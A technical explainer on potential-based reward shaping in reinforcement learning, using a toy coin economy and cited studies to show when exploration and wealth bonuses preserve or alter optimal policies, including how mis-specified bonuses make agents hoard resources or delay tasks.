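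Okudo and Yamada found that a potential that is high only in the subgoal states did not work well. The agent loses the gain as soon as it leaves the subgoal. If the potential counts completed subgoals instead, an agent whose subgoal was to buy materials keeps the higher potential after it uses them up. The agent should be able to observe this count, for the same reason that it should observe the price. Okudo and Yamada asked people to name subgoals for two navigation tasks and a robot picking task, and agents trained with these subgoals learned faster than those trained with the other methods in the comparison.

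A potential can depend on what an agent knows as well as on its actions. In an economy where rivals' stocks are hidden, an agent may hold a belief b, a set of probabilities for the states it cannot see. Forbes and colleagues credit Eck and others with extending the theorem to bonuses of the form γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). Lidayan and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to learning as a whole, using a Bayes-adaptive decision process in which the state combines the agent's physical situation with what it has learned about its environment. A potential over these states can reward an agent for learning the prices in a new market without changing which way of exploring is best.

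A reward for surprise does not usually have this form. Forbes and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting places where it could not predict what would happen, and that became "addicted" to a screen of random images. A trading agent could similarly keep watching a random price feed and never buy anything.

### Repaying exploration bonuses

Rewards for novelty or surprise, a type of intrinsic motivation, often depend on the agent's entire training history. Forbes and colleagues propose potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method for adding these rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the method subtracts the total, scaled up to offset discounting.

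Suppose an agent in the eight-coin environment gets a bonus of 2 each time it keeps its coins, and it keeps them three times before spending them. Discounted to the start, the bonuses are worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. When the agent spends the coins at the fourth step, it loses 5.42 ÷ 0.9³ = 7.43 in reward, which is also worth 5.42 at the start. The two cancel, leaving only the project's discounted reward of 7.29. Spending at once is worth 10 and is still the best policy.

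The proof assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. This is true of a bonus for present holdings, but not of empowerment, a bonus for how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. The proof also assumes that the episode ends. An agent that can hoard its coins forever never reaches the repayment, so it collects 20 in bonuses, more than the 10 it would get for the project. The experimenter therefore has to limit the length of the episode and collect the repayment when time runs out.

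Even with a limit, the deduction that cancels the earlier bonuses can become very large. After 100 steps of keeping, the agent in this example would lose about 753,000 when it buys a project worth 10, so it may learn early in training to avoid buying. Forbes and colleagues deal with part of the problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step, which makes the expected deduction zero.

A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the experimenter collect the repayment sooner. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, define a matching function m, where m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The new bonus is

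F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over i from 0 to t.

The shares of each bonus must add up to 1, and none can be subtracted from the reward before the agent has received that bonus. PBIM is the special case in which every share is subtracted at the last step. The paper also proves that every bonus that meets the condition on the remainder can be written in the general form.

If the delay is one step, the agent that keeps its resources receives 2, then 2 − 2/0.9 = −0.22 for each further step, and −2.22 when it spends them. Using wealth as a potential had a similar effect, with a small penalty for idle coins and a large one for spending them. A fixed delay is also safe in a task that never ends, provided the bonus is bounded, because the discounted value of the deduction still to come shrinks to zero.

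Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The exploration bonus was α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to its current position in that episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that waits one step loses at most 0.005 of the goal's value but earns a bonus of 0.0125 for a second step in the same place, so it may get more reward by stalling. The results at this setting were as follows.

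| Bonus | Training steps to convergence | Mean steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Exploration bonus, never repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
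| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Without a bonus, the agent rarely found the goal within the 640-step limit. The plain exploration bonus helped it reach the goal, but by a slow route, and GRM gave shorter episodes. PBIM without the average subtracted leaves the optimal policy unchanged in theory, but the agent failed to learn that policy, and the same could happen in economic tasks.

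### Leaving part of the bonus in place

Longer tasks are harder for these methods. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The exploration bonus rewarded the agent for observations that a second network predicted badly. Agents trained with PBIM never earned any base reward, because the amounts subtracted at the end of the long episodes grew exponentially. Agents trained with GRM did significantly worse than those trained with the plain bonus. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, then declined as the bonus's weight approached zero halfway through training, which suggests that they still needed the bonus.

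Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are best. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the base reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy on base reward, ADOPS lowers the action's bonus just enough to keep it worse on the combined reward. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it so.

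With true optimal values, ADOPS cuts a bonus of 2 for keeping in the eight-coin environment to slightly less than 1, because the full bonus would raise the return from keeping once and then spending from 9 to 11, above the 10 for spending at once. Spending at once is still optimal, but keeping forever now earns slightly less than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so an agent that never buys anything does almost as well on the combined reward as one that buys the project immediately. A potential-based bonus would have kept the gap between them at 10. The narrow gap under ADOPS is a serious weakness for an experimenter worried about hoarding, because small errors in learning could be enough to make the agent keep its coins.

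ADOPS allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on future actions. Its proof assumes that training settles only on policies that no single change of action would clearly improve. ADOPS also needs accurate value estimates, so an agent that underestimates a project early in training may adjust the bonus in the wrong direction. Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the adjustments as the estimates improve. With 20 runs of each method, this version performed best in the game and significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038).

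### Several agents

In a market with several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko prove in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary decision problem, so the single-agent theorem applies and the bonus doesn't change that agent's best reply.

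The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. Suppose two agents hold 8 coins each and act once. If both spend, a joint project gives each of them 10. An agent that keeps its coins earns 4 whatever the other does, and one that spends alone earns 0. Both spending is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping. With Φ = c × coins and a terminal potential of zero, every action carries the same bonus of −8c, so both remain equilibria.

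Devlin and Kudenko also show that the bonus is still equivalent to starting estimates in a Q-table. Suppose both agents use a learning rate of 0.5, always choose the action with the higher estimate, and try "Keep" first. Without a bonus, both estimates start at 0. The estimate for keeping rises to 2 while the estimate for spending stays at 0, so the agents keep their coins from then on. With c = 1, both estimates start at 8. The estimate for keeping falls to 6, so both agents try spending. Its estimate rises to 9, and they continue to spend. Here a bonus based on coins leads the agents to spend them, though a different potential could leave them in the poorer equilibrium.

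Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) added potential-based bonuses to difference rewards, which measure what each agent contributes to the group's result. The agents learned up to 23.8 times faster, or reached joint policies up to 196 per cent better, than agents with difference rewards alone. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested bonuses for spacing and team roles in simulated football and attributed such effects to exploration.

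This complicates research on acquisitive agents. Agents may hoard when trained with a bonus and invest when trained without one, even if the bonus has no holdings leak. Hoarding may already be an equilibrium of the base game, and the bonus may only make the agents more likely to learn it.

Some experimenters keep rewards separate, for example one for profit and one for pollution, and look for the Pareto front. This is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping also leaves this front unchanged, for one agent or several.

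The same reasoning applies to wealth measured against rivals. Suppose an agent's potential is c times its lead over a rival, and both start with 8 coins. The agent can pay 1 coin to destroy 3 of the rival's, which gives it a lead of 7 − 5 = 2. With γ = 0.9, its bonus for this is 0.9 × 2c = 1.8c. If the episode ends at the next step, the agent loses 2c, which is worth 1.8c when discounted to the start, so the sabotage earns no bonus overall. An agent that is 5 coins behind has a potential of −5c and receives 0.9 × (−5c) + 5c = 0.5c for doing nothing. This bonus also cancels over the episode, so it doesn't reward the agent for being poor.

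Measuring wealth as a share of all the coins in the economy brings back the problem with market prices. Suppose the bonus is the change in an agent's coins divided by the current total. Without discounting, gaining 2 coins when the total is 10 adds 0.2 to the agent's reward, and losing them when the total is 20 subtracts 0.1. The agent can repeat this cycle and gain 0.1 each time. To avoid this, the experimenter has to calculate the agent's share before and after each step, using the total at that time.

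## Bonuses for the amount held at each step

A level bonus rewards the agent at every step in proportion to what it holds at the end of that step:

F(s, a, s′) = c × holdings(s′).

It works like rent. The agent collects it for as long as it keeps its holdings, and the income stops when it spends them. In the eight-coin environment, an agent that keeps its coins receives 8c per step, so keeping them forever gives it

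8c + 0.9 × 8c + 0.81 × 8c + … = 8c ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80c.

An agent that spends at once has no coins left, so it gets no bonus and earns 10 from the project. Hoarding is therefore better when 80c exceeds 10, or c exceeds 0.125. The value 0.125 is the critical coefficient, the bonus weight above which the optimal policy changes. The bonus of 2 per step of keeping the coins in earlier examples is a level bonus with c = 0.25, twice the critical value.

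A weight below 0.125 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it reduces how much return the agent loses by waiting. With c = 0.1, keeping the coins for one step and then spending them is worth 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, against 10 for spending at once. The bonus cuts the difference from 1 to 0.2, so a small error in the agent's estimates is enough to make it wait.

A potential-based bonus can give the agent the same 8c for each step it keeps its coins, if holding them has a potential of −80c. But the agent then also receives 80c when it spends them, which makes up for the later 8c bonuses it gives up. The holdings leak is this final 80c, which the level bonus leaves out.

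### Discounting and growing wealth

If the agent holds H coins and the project is worth V, the critical coefficient is (1 − γ)V/H. It falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, because the agent gives more weight to the bonuses it will collect later.

| Discount factor γ | Return from keeping forever | Critical coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16c | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 80c | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 800c | 0.0125 |
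| 0.999 | 8,000c | 0.00125 |

A weight of 0.05 is safe at γ = 0.9 but four times the critical value at γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor so that an agent plans further ahead may therefore turn a harmless bonus into one that leads the agent to hoard.

The critical coefficient is also lower if the agent can keep earning. Suppose it has 8 coins and can work for one more at each step. If it works forever, its bonuses are 9c, 10c, 11c and so on, and their discounted total is 180c. This exceeds the 10 from buying the project immediately when c is above about 0.056, less than half the earlier threshold. With c = 0.08, working for one step and then buying the project is worth 0.72 + 9 = 9.72, which is less than 10, but working forever is worth 14.4. An experimenter who checked only short delays would wrongly conclude that the bonus was safe.

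### Delaying the end of an episode

A time limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the eight-coin episode lasts at most 100 steps and c = 0.2. The agent gets the highest return by keeping its coins for 99 steps and buying the project on the last one, when spending them no longer forfeits any future bonus. An experimenter who counted completed projects would find one in every episode, although the delay reduces the project's discounted value from 10 to about 0.0003.

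The agent may delay a task even when finishing it spends no coins, because the bonus stops when the episode ends. Suppose the task is worth 10 and completing it ends the episode. Finishing at once earns 10 + 8c, since the agent still has its coins after that step. Waiting forever earns 80c, which is more when c is above about 0.139.

### Bonuses for unused supplies

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, tested a level bonus on robots that could not replace their supplies during an episode. They had found that standard learning methods waste such supplies. In a task where a car had to deliver goods to the top of a hill, PPO, a common method, ran out of goods after about 20 steps on average, usually far below the top. The agent couldn't learn that unloading at the top earns a reward, because it had nothing left to unload.

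An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for what it has left. Wang and colleagues did this in two comparison methods by adding

c × (I(s) + α)/(I_max + α)

to the reward at each step, where I(s) is the remaining supply, I_max is the initial supply and α is a constant. The first method, SACRB, adds the bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The second, SurpriseRB, also adds a reward for surprise. Their own method, RAEB, multiplies the surprise reward by the resource term instead of adding the two.

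They compared the methods on two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In Delivery Ant, the robot starts with four units of goods and earns 100 for unloading at an unknown destination. In Electric Ant, it has a limited charge and earns 100 for reaching the destination, plus up to 100 more for its remaining charge. In both tasks, an episode ends on success. RAEB did significantly better on both tasks than SACRB and SurpriseRB, the two methods with the added bonus. On Delivery Ant, those two struggled to beat an agent acting at random.

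Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to scale. The surprise reward and the resource bonus can differ so much in size that one outweighs the other when they are added, and SurpriseRB was sensitive to the choice of c. They also tested RAEB without its surprise component and found that the resource term alone encourages an agent to save supplies without using them.

A changed optimum would produce that behaviour, and the task details allow a rough estimate of when the optimum would change. With a full load, the bonus in Delivery Ant is c per step for any α. The discount factor is 0.99, so carrying the goods forever is worth 100c, while delivering them earns 100 and ends the episode. The critical coefficient is therefore about 1.

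In Electric Ant, the robot uses no charge when it stands still. It starts with about twice the charge that a trained agent needs, so a good run ends with half the charge left and a reward of about 150. Wang and colleagues set RAEB's α to 2.5 times the initial charge on this task, so a half-full battery gives a bonus of 0.86c per step. If c were above about 1.8, a robot about to arrive would earn more by stopping just short of the destination. Even an almost empty battery would give 0.71c per step, so with this α the bonus mostly rewards keeping the episode going.

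The results do not show whether the added bonus changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning. Wang and colleagues report learning curves for the two methods but do not compare c with a threshold. Low scores on Delivery Ant are also weak evidence that the optimal policy changed, because agents without any resource bonus did badly too. After a million steps, SAC had an average return of 2.15 and the surprise method 1.25, out of a possible 100. RAEB had reached only 11.13 after its first 100,000 steps. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the failing robots still had their goods at the end of the episode. A robot that had learned to hoard would still have a full load, whereas one that had learned nothing would probably have dropped it.

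### Inventory penalties in market making

In finance, the level term is often negative. A market maker is a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell an asset, and earns the difference between the two prices. If it buys more than it sells, it accumulates stock and may lose money when the price falls. It can also owe stock, and then it loses money when the price rises. Designers therefore often subtract an amount proportional to |Q| from the reward at each step, where Q is the inventory, which is negative when the market maker owes stock.

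Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, combine such a penalty with a potential-based bonus. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward at each step is

cash flow + (Qₙ₊₁pₙ₊₁ − Qₙpₙ) − k|Qₙ₊₁|,

where p is the market price and k is the risk weight. The term in brackets is the correct form of the market-price bonus described earlier, so it cancels over the episode and serves only to speed up learning. The penalty does not cancel, and Cheridito and Weiss include it to make profits less variable, even at the cost of lower average profits. It is therefore part of the base reward, and the term in brackets is the shaping bonus.

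They trained agents with k = 0.01 and with k = 0 in three simulated markets, then tested each on 10,000 episodes. The maximum order size was either 2 or 20 lots (units of trade). The table gives the mean cash flow, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Other traders in the market | Maximum lots | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2 | 7.95 (8.20) | 6.03 (2.81) |
| Noise | 20 | 5.35 (2.39) | 4.66 (1.41) |
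| Noise and tactical | 2 | 9.55 (3.05) | 9.11 (2.20) |
| Noise and tactical | 20 | 5.72 (1.28) | 5.68 (1.03) |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 2 | 9.05 (3.55) | 8.55 (2.40) |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 20 | 5.16 (1.35) | 4.99 (1.07) |

Noise traders submit orders at random, while the other two groups react to imbalances between buy and sell orders. In all six cases the penalty lowered both the mean and the spread of the results, as expected if it moved the optimum towards lower risk. These results are better evidence of a changed optimum than the robot experiments, because the weight is known and the agents without the penalty learned well enough to earn more.

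The penalty was also small. The agent makes 20 decisions per episode, so holding one lot throughout incurs a total penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the initial gap between the buying and selling prices. Yet in the first row, the penalty reduced the standard deviation by about two-thirds and the mean by about a quarter. The effect was weaker where other traders reacted to the state of the market, and Cheridito and Weiss suggest that varying the risk weight with market conditions might work better there.

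An earlier design adjusts to price movements automatically. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the agent's profit and subtract a share η of any gain from price movements on the stock it holds, while leaving losses in full. The deduction is

max(0, η × inventory × price change).

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, this deduction has the same effect on average as a level penalty, though it isn't one, because it is zero when the price moves against the agent. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares, the price moves up or down by 0.5 at each step, and η = 0.6. The deduction is 30 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 15 per step. Twice as many shares or price movements twice as large would double this average. If the designer instead reduces gains and losses by the same proportion, the average deduction is zero and the agent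 has no new reason to hold less.

Spooner and Savani tested these rewards on order records for ten stocks. On the stock they examined most closely, agents went from holding large, one-sided inventories to small, balanced ones as η rose, and their policies became "fundamentally different" at around η = 0.1. With η = 0.6, daily profits varied less on all ten stocks than under the plain profit reward. Average profit rose on five stocks and fell on the other five.

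A changed optimum cannot by itself explain the increases in profit. If an agent trained on plain profit earned less on average than another agent, it had not found the most profitable policy for the test days. Spooner and Savani also observed that training was unstable without the deduction, because large gains and losses on inventory made the value of each state hard to estimate. The deduction therefore both changed the agent's goal and made learning easier, and we cannot separate the two effects from the profits alone.

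*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several of these rewards over 150 test sessions. Agents trained on plain profit had much worse profit and inventory control than the others. Agents penalized for their full inventory at each step controlled it well but had lower returns than the best alternatives. Those trained with Spooner and Savani's one-sided deduction were more profitable but controlled inventory poorly.

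Designers can also treat the end of trading separately. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) uses a running penalty until the last step, then replaces it with a penalty proportional to the square of the agent's remaining inventory. The final penalty for holding 8 units is therefore four times the penalty for holding 4.

A level penalty that is too strong can stop an agent from saving for something it needs. Suppose the agent that starts with 5 coins and works for 3 more is penalized k per coin at each step and can throw its coins away. Working and then buying the project is worth 7.29 − 18.78k. This is negative when k is above about 0.39, so the agent does better to throw away the coins and earn nothing.

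### Territory that earns reward at every step

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test environments, includes a group of games called *Territory* that reward players for the walls they control. A player claims a wall by painting it in the player's own colour. If nobody else paints over the wall, the paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then earns its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99 and no end to the game, a wall that the player never loses gives an expected discounted reward of 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, counted from when the paint dries, or about 0.78, counted from when the player paints it.

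The formula is the same as a level bonus with c = 0.01, but here the reward defines the task. The players' goal is to hold walls, so a player that claims as many as it can defend is following the base reward, and there is no holdings leak.

The same reward can make attacking other players worthwhile. Two hits from a player's beam permanently remove a rival and free all its walls. If the rival held 20 walls, they could be worth up to 20 × 0.78 = 15.6 to an attacker able to repaint them at once. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that when the other players do nothing, it is rational to claim a very large share of the map, or even to remove them and claim all of it. But attacking also has drawbacks, because two hits destroy a wall for good and a player that invades its neighbour leaves its own territory undefended.

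Some of the test scenarios include very aggressive agents that often invade their neighbours. The designers gave these agents no extra reward for attacking, but the agents became aggressive while training alongside others that had one. An observer who saw only the invasions might wrongly conclude that the invaders had a bonus for attacking or for land.

CogsGuard, a team game described on the Python package index PyPI, also rewards agents at every tick in proportion to the territory they control. Teams score points at each tick by capturing and defending junctions, so this reward also matches the aim of the game.

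In *Paintball: Capture the Flag*, also from *Melting Pot 2.0*, teams try to capture each other's flag, and territory only helps them do it. Players gain health while standing on their own team's colour and lose it on the other team's. Because agents acting at random rarely capture the flag, the designers suggest extra training rewards, but none for holding territory. The suggestions include 5 for picking up the flag and 1 for hitting an opponent, alongside 25 for the team when it captures the flag.

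A bonus of 0.01 per painted square at each step would be a level bonus, and it could change the best strategy. Suppose a team can capture the flag only by leaving 30 squares undefended and losing them for good. With γ = 0.99, those squares are worth 30 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 30 in future bonuses, more than the 25 for the capture, so the team does better to guard the squares.

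## Bonuses for changes in wealth, and payment for final holdings

A change bonus is equal to the rise or fall in an agent's holdings over a step:

F(s, a, s′) = c(W′ − W),

where W is what the agent holds before the step and W′ is what it holds afterwards. An agent that keeps its coins gets nothing, so this bonus seems to avoid the steady income that makes a level bonus dangerous. It also looks very similar to a potential-based bonus with Φ = cW, which would be γcW′ − cW. The only difference is the discount factor in front of W′, but leaving it out is enough to create a holdings leak.

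### The missing discount factor

Adding γcW′ to the change bonus and subtracting it again gives

c(W′ − W) = [γcW′ − cW] + (1 − γ)cW′.

The part in brackets is potential-based and doesn't affect the optimal policy. The rest is a level bonus with weight (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9, an experimenter who gives a reward of 1 for each coin gained is in effect also giving 0.1 per step for each coin held.

In the eight-coin environment, the potential-based part is −0.8c and the level part is 0.8c for each step the agent keeps its coins, so they cancel. When the agent spends the coins, the potential-based part is −8c and the level part is zero. Spending at once is worth 10 − 8c and keeping the coins forever is worth 0, so hoarding is optimal when c is above 1.25. This matches the critical coefficient of 0.125 for a level bonus, since 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125.

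With c = 1, the level part has a weight of 0.1, as before. Spending at once is still optimal, but by waiting one step the agent loses 0.2 instead of 1.

For a project worth V that uses up H coins, the critical coefficient is V/H. It doesn't depend on γ, because the agent loses cH in bonus at the same moment as it gains V. The coefficient c therefore acts as a minimum rate of return, and the agent buys a project only if it earns more than c of base reward per coin. Suppose the agent can afford two projects that use up 8 coins each, one worth 10 and the other worth 4. With c = 1, it buys the first but refuses the second, because 4 − 8 = −4, although it should buy both under the base reward. When many purchases are possible, the safe range for c therefore depends on the required purchase that earns the least base reward per coin.

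As with a level bonus, the critical coefficient is lower if the agent can keep earning. If it can work for one more coin at each step, working forever gives c ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10c. Buying the project immediately gives 10 − 8c, which is less than 10c when c is above about 0.56. At c = 0.8, buying immediately gives 3.6 and working forever gives 8.

### Why designers drop the discount factor

The discount factor is easy to drop because its effect on a single step can look like a mistake. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) splits a potential-based bonus into progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). The paper's agents had to cross a grid, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. The per-step term is then positive, so an agent gets a small bonus even for turning on the spot or walking into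 a wall. When the potential is wealth, the term is negative, and an agent loses some reward on each step that it holds coins without gaining or spending any.

These payments cancel over a whole episode only after discounting, and training logs often show undiscounted totals. Suppose the eight-coin episode lasts at most 100 steps and the terminal potential is zero. An agent that keeps its coins throughout receives −0.8c on each of the first 99 steps and −8c on the last, for a total of −87.2c. An agent that spends them all on the first step receives −8c. After discounting, both totals are −8c. An experimenter who sees only the undiscounted log may conclude that the bonus punishes saving and remove γ to correct this, which would turn a safe bonus into one that rewards saving.

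The per-step term can still affect learning, because common algorithms adjust the policy using rewards from short stretches of an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this term when some of their agents got stuck in loops and never learned the task. But shifting the potential so that standing still carried a small penalty did not solve the problem, so the term alone can't explain the loops.

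*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards designed with language models, notes that its generated rewards also do not enforce the discount correction, so policy invariance is not guaranteed.

### Payment for final wealth

Without discounting (γ = 1), the level part of a change bonus disappears. Over an episode of T steps, the bonuses add up to

c(W₁ − W₀) + c(W₂ − W₁) + … + c(W_T − W_{T−1}) = c(W_T − W₀).

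The agent can't change its starting wealth, W₀, so the bonus amounts to a reward of c for each coin it holds at the end. The experimenter could instead give a single reward of cW_T on the last step and get the same optimal policies.

In this undiscounted case, a potential-based bonus has the same formula as the bonus for changes in wealth at every step except the last, where the zero terminal potential subtracts cW_T. The whole leak comes from leaving out that subtraction.

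Suppose an agent with 8 coins has 100 steps, can work for one coin per step, and doesn't discount. The project is worth 10 whenever the agent buys it, so the base reward is the same whether it buys on the first step or the last. Any positive c makes waiting better, because buying at once gives 10 − 8c, while working for 99 steps and then buying gives 10 + 91c. If c is above about 1.11, the agent does best by working all 100 steps and never buying the project, which gives 100c.

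### Potential left over at the end

Even with the discount factor restored, the bonus can change the optimal policy if the potential of the final state is not zero. The discounted bonuses over an episode sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) traces the problem to the first term. The agent's actions determine the final state, s_N, so they can also change the value of that term.

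His example has two final states. Entering the first earns no base reward, and its potential is 1,000. Entering the second earns 100, and its potential is 10. The agent arrives from a state with a potential of zero, so with the bonus, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent wrongly chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final step's bonus to zero, but he shows that this doesn't work, because the same difference can arise one step earlier. Suppose the agent must pass through a room with a potential of 1,000 to reach the first final state, and a room with a potential of 10 to reach the second. It receives a bonus of 1,000γ or 10γ on entering the room, and a final bonus of zero doesn't cancel it. If the final state's potential is zero instead, the last bonus is −1,000 or −10, which cancels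 the earlier one after discounting.

With several agents, a leftover potential can also create new equilibria. Grześ discusses a game in which two agents each receive 10 if they make matching choices and −10 if they don't, while the first agent can take a safe route that gives both of them 9. A mismatch is not an equilibrium in this game. But if there is no discounting and the state after a mismatch has a potential of 25, while all other potentials are zero, a mismatch gives each agent 15 and becomes an equilibrium. Matching is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by changing its choice.

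### Time limits and true endings

Experimenters are most likely to leave a nonzero final potential when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the potential is zero after the agent buys the project, but is 8c if the agent still has its 8 coins at the limit of 10 steps. Spending at once gives 10 − 8c. Keeping the coins until the limit gives −8c + 0.9¹⁰ × 8c, where the last term is about 2.79c. Hoarding is therefore optimal when c is above about 3.58, even though every bonus has the correct formula.

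| Discount factor γ | Time limit | Leftover potential | Critical coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.79c | 3.58 |
| 0.9 | 100 steps | 0.0002c | about 47,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 2.93c | 3.41 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 steps | 0.0003c | about 29,000 |
| 1 | any | 8c | 1.25 |

A long limit makes the leftover negligible if γ is well below 1. But without discounting, the leftover is the full 8c at any limit, and the critical coefficient is the same as for a change bonus.

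Grześ recommends a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can have its usual potential earlier in the episode, so 8 coins can have a potential of 8c at step 5 and zero at step 10, when the episode stops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero only when the agent reached the goal or died, and kept the usual potential at the time limit.

Which rule is correct depends on how the learner treats the limit. If the limit is part of the task, the state reached there has no further value. If the limit only divides an ongoing task into shorter runs, the learner should add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing (bootstrapping). A potential-based bonus lowers this estimate by Φ(s_T), so the last bonus must keep its potential term to cancel the reduction.

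| How the learner treats the limit | Potential kept | Potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| As the end of the task | γᵀΦ(s_T) left over, which rewards holdings | Cancels |
| As a pause, with an estimate of later reward | Cancels | −γᵀΦ(s_T) left over, which penalises holdings |

In the eight-coin environment with c = 1 and a 10-step limit, a mismatch between the potential and the learner adds or subtracts 2.79 for an agent that still has its coins.

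Some researchers deliberately keep a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that if the only base reward is for reaching a goal, a zero terminal potential gives all failed episodes from the same start the same return. An agent that has saved 7 of the 8 coins it needs when time runs out gets the same return as one that has saved 2. A nonzero terminal potential would favour the first agent, but it could also make hoarding optimal.

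They therefore train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the reward with the bonus and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the base reward alone and provides the final policy. They prove that the second learner converges to the optimal policy for the base reward if it can learn from actions chosen by another policy and the first learner keeps trying every action. An experimenter using this method could ignore hoarding by the first learner and examine only the second.

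Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, argue that tasks with a goal don't need this extra learner, which doubles the computation. They prove that a leftover potential does not change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the time limit, and conclude that experimenters can ignore it if the goal is reachable in time. In their test on a grid of eight rooms, an agent with a single learner did better than one using the two-learner method.

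The ranking result doesn't apply to agents that hoard, because they never reach the goal. In the eight-coin environment, the agent can reach the goal in a single step, but with a 10-step limit and c = 5 it does better by keeping its coins. The conclusion holds only if an agent can't get more from the potential it has at the step limit than from finishing the task.

For tasks in general, Canonaco and colleagues calculate a time limit that is long enough to preserve the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, a limit of H steps is enough when

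γᴴ < (V_best − V_second) ÷ (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)),

where V_best and V_second are the values of the best and second-best policies. In the eight-coin environment with c = 5, the best plan is worth 10 and waiting for one step first is worth 9. The right-hand side is therefore 1 ÷ (40 + 100), which requires 47 steps. A direct calculation shows that 14 are enough. The formula is cautious because it has to cover every task with the same limits on rewards and potentials.

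### Debt and bankruptcy

A zero terminal potential can mislead an agent early in training if potentials elsewhere are negative. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids contained lava, which ended the episode. Since every other state had a negative potential, stepping into the lava earned an immediate positive bonus, often larger than the bonus for a step towards the goal. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents died in the lava more than twice as often during early training. Dying was never optimal, because the bonuses over the whole episode added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal.

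Similarly, an agent that owes 5 coins has a potential of −5c. If bankruptcy ends the episode, the agent receives 5c for going bankrupt. The theorem still guarantees that this doesn't change the optimal policy, but an inexperienced agent may go bankrupt repeatedly before it learns how to earn.

The experimenter can move such payments to other steps by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final one. In the eight-coin environment, for example, Φ = c(coins − 8) makes the bonus zero both for keeping 8 coins and for spending them. An agent that starts with 5 coins and works for 3 more receives 1.2c, 1.1c and c, then nothing when it buys the project. The discounted total is 3c, which again equals −Φ(s₀). The disadvantage is that the agent also receives 0.3c for each step it stays idle with 5 coins.

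### Wealth that compounds

In a task that never ends, the invariance theorem requires the discounted potential to shrink to zero. A potential based on wealth may not do so, because wealth that earns interest has no upper limit.

Suppose the eight coins grow by 2 per cent per step and γ = 0.99. The potential cW then grows faster than discounting reduces it, because 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. An agent that keeps its coins receives a bonus of 0.0098cW at every step, and the discounted total grows without limit, so hoarding is better than buying the project for any positive c. With c = 0.01, the hoarding agent takes about 500 steps to overtake one that spent its coins at once.

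Using the logarithm of wealth as the potential avoids this problem. If wealth grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises by a roughly constant amount per step, while the discount shrinks exponentially. Adding 1 to wealth before taking the logarithm keeps the potential finite when the agent has no money.

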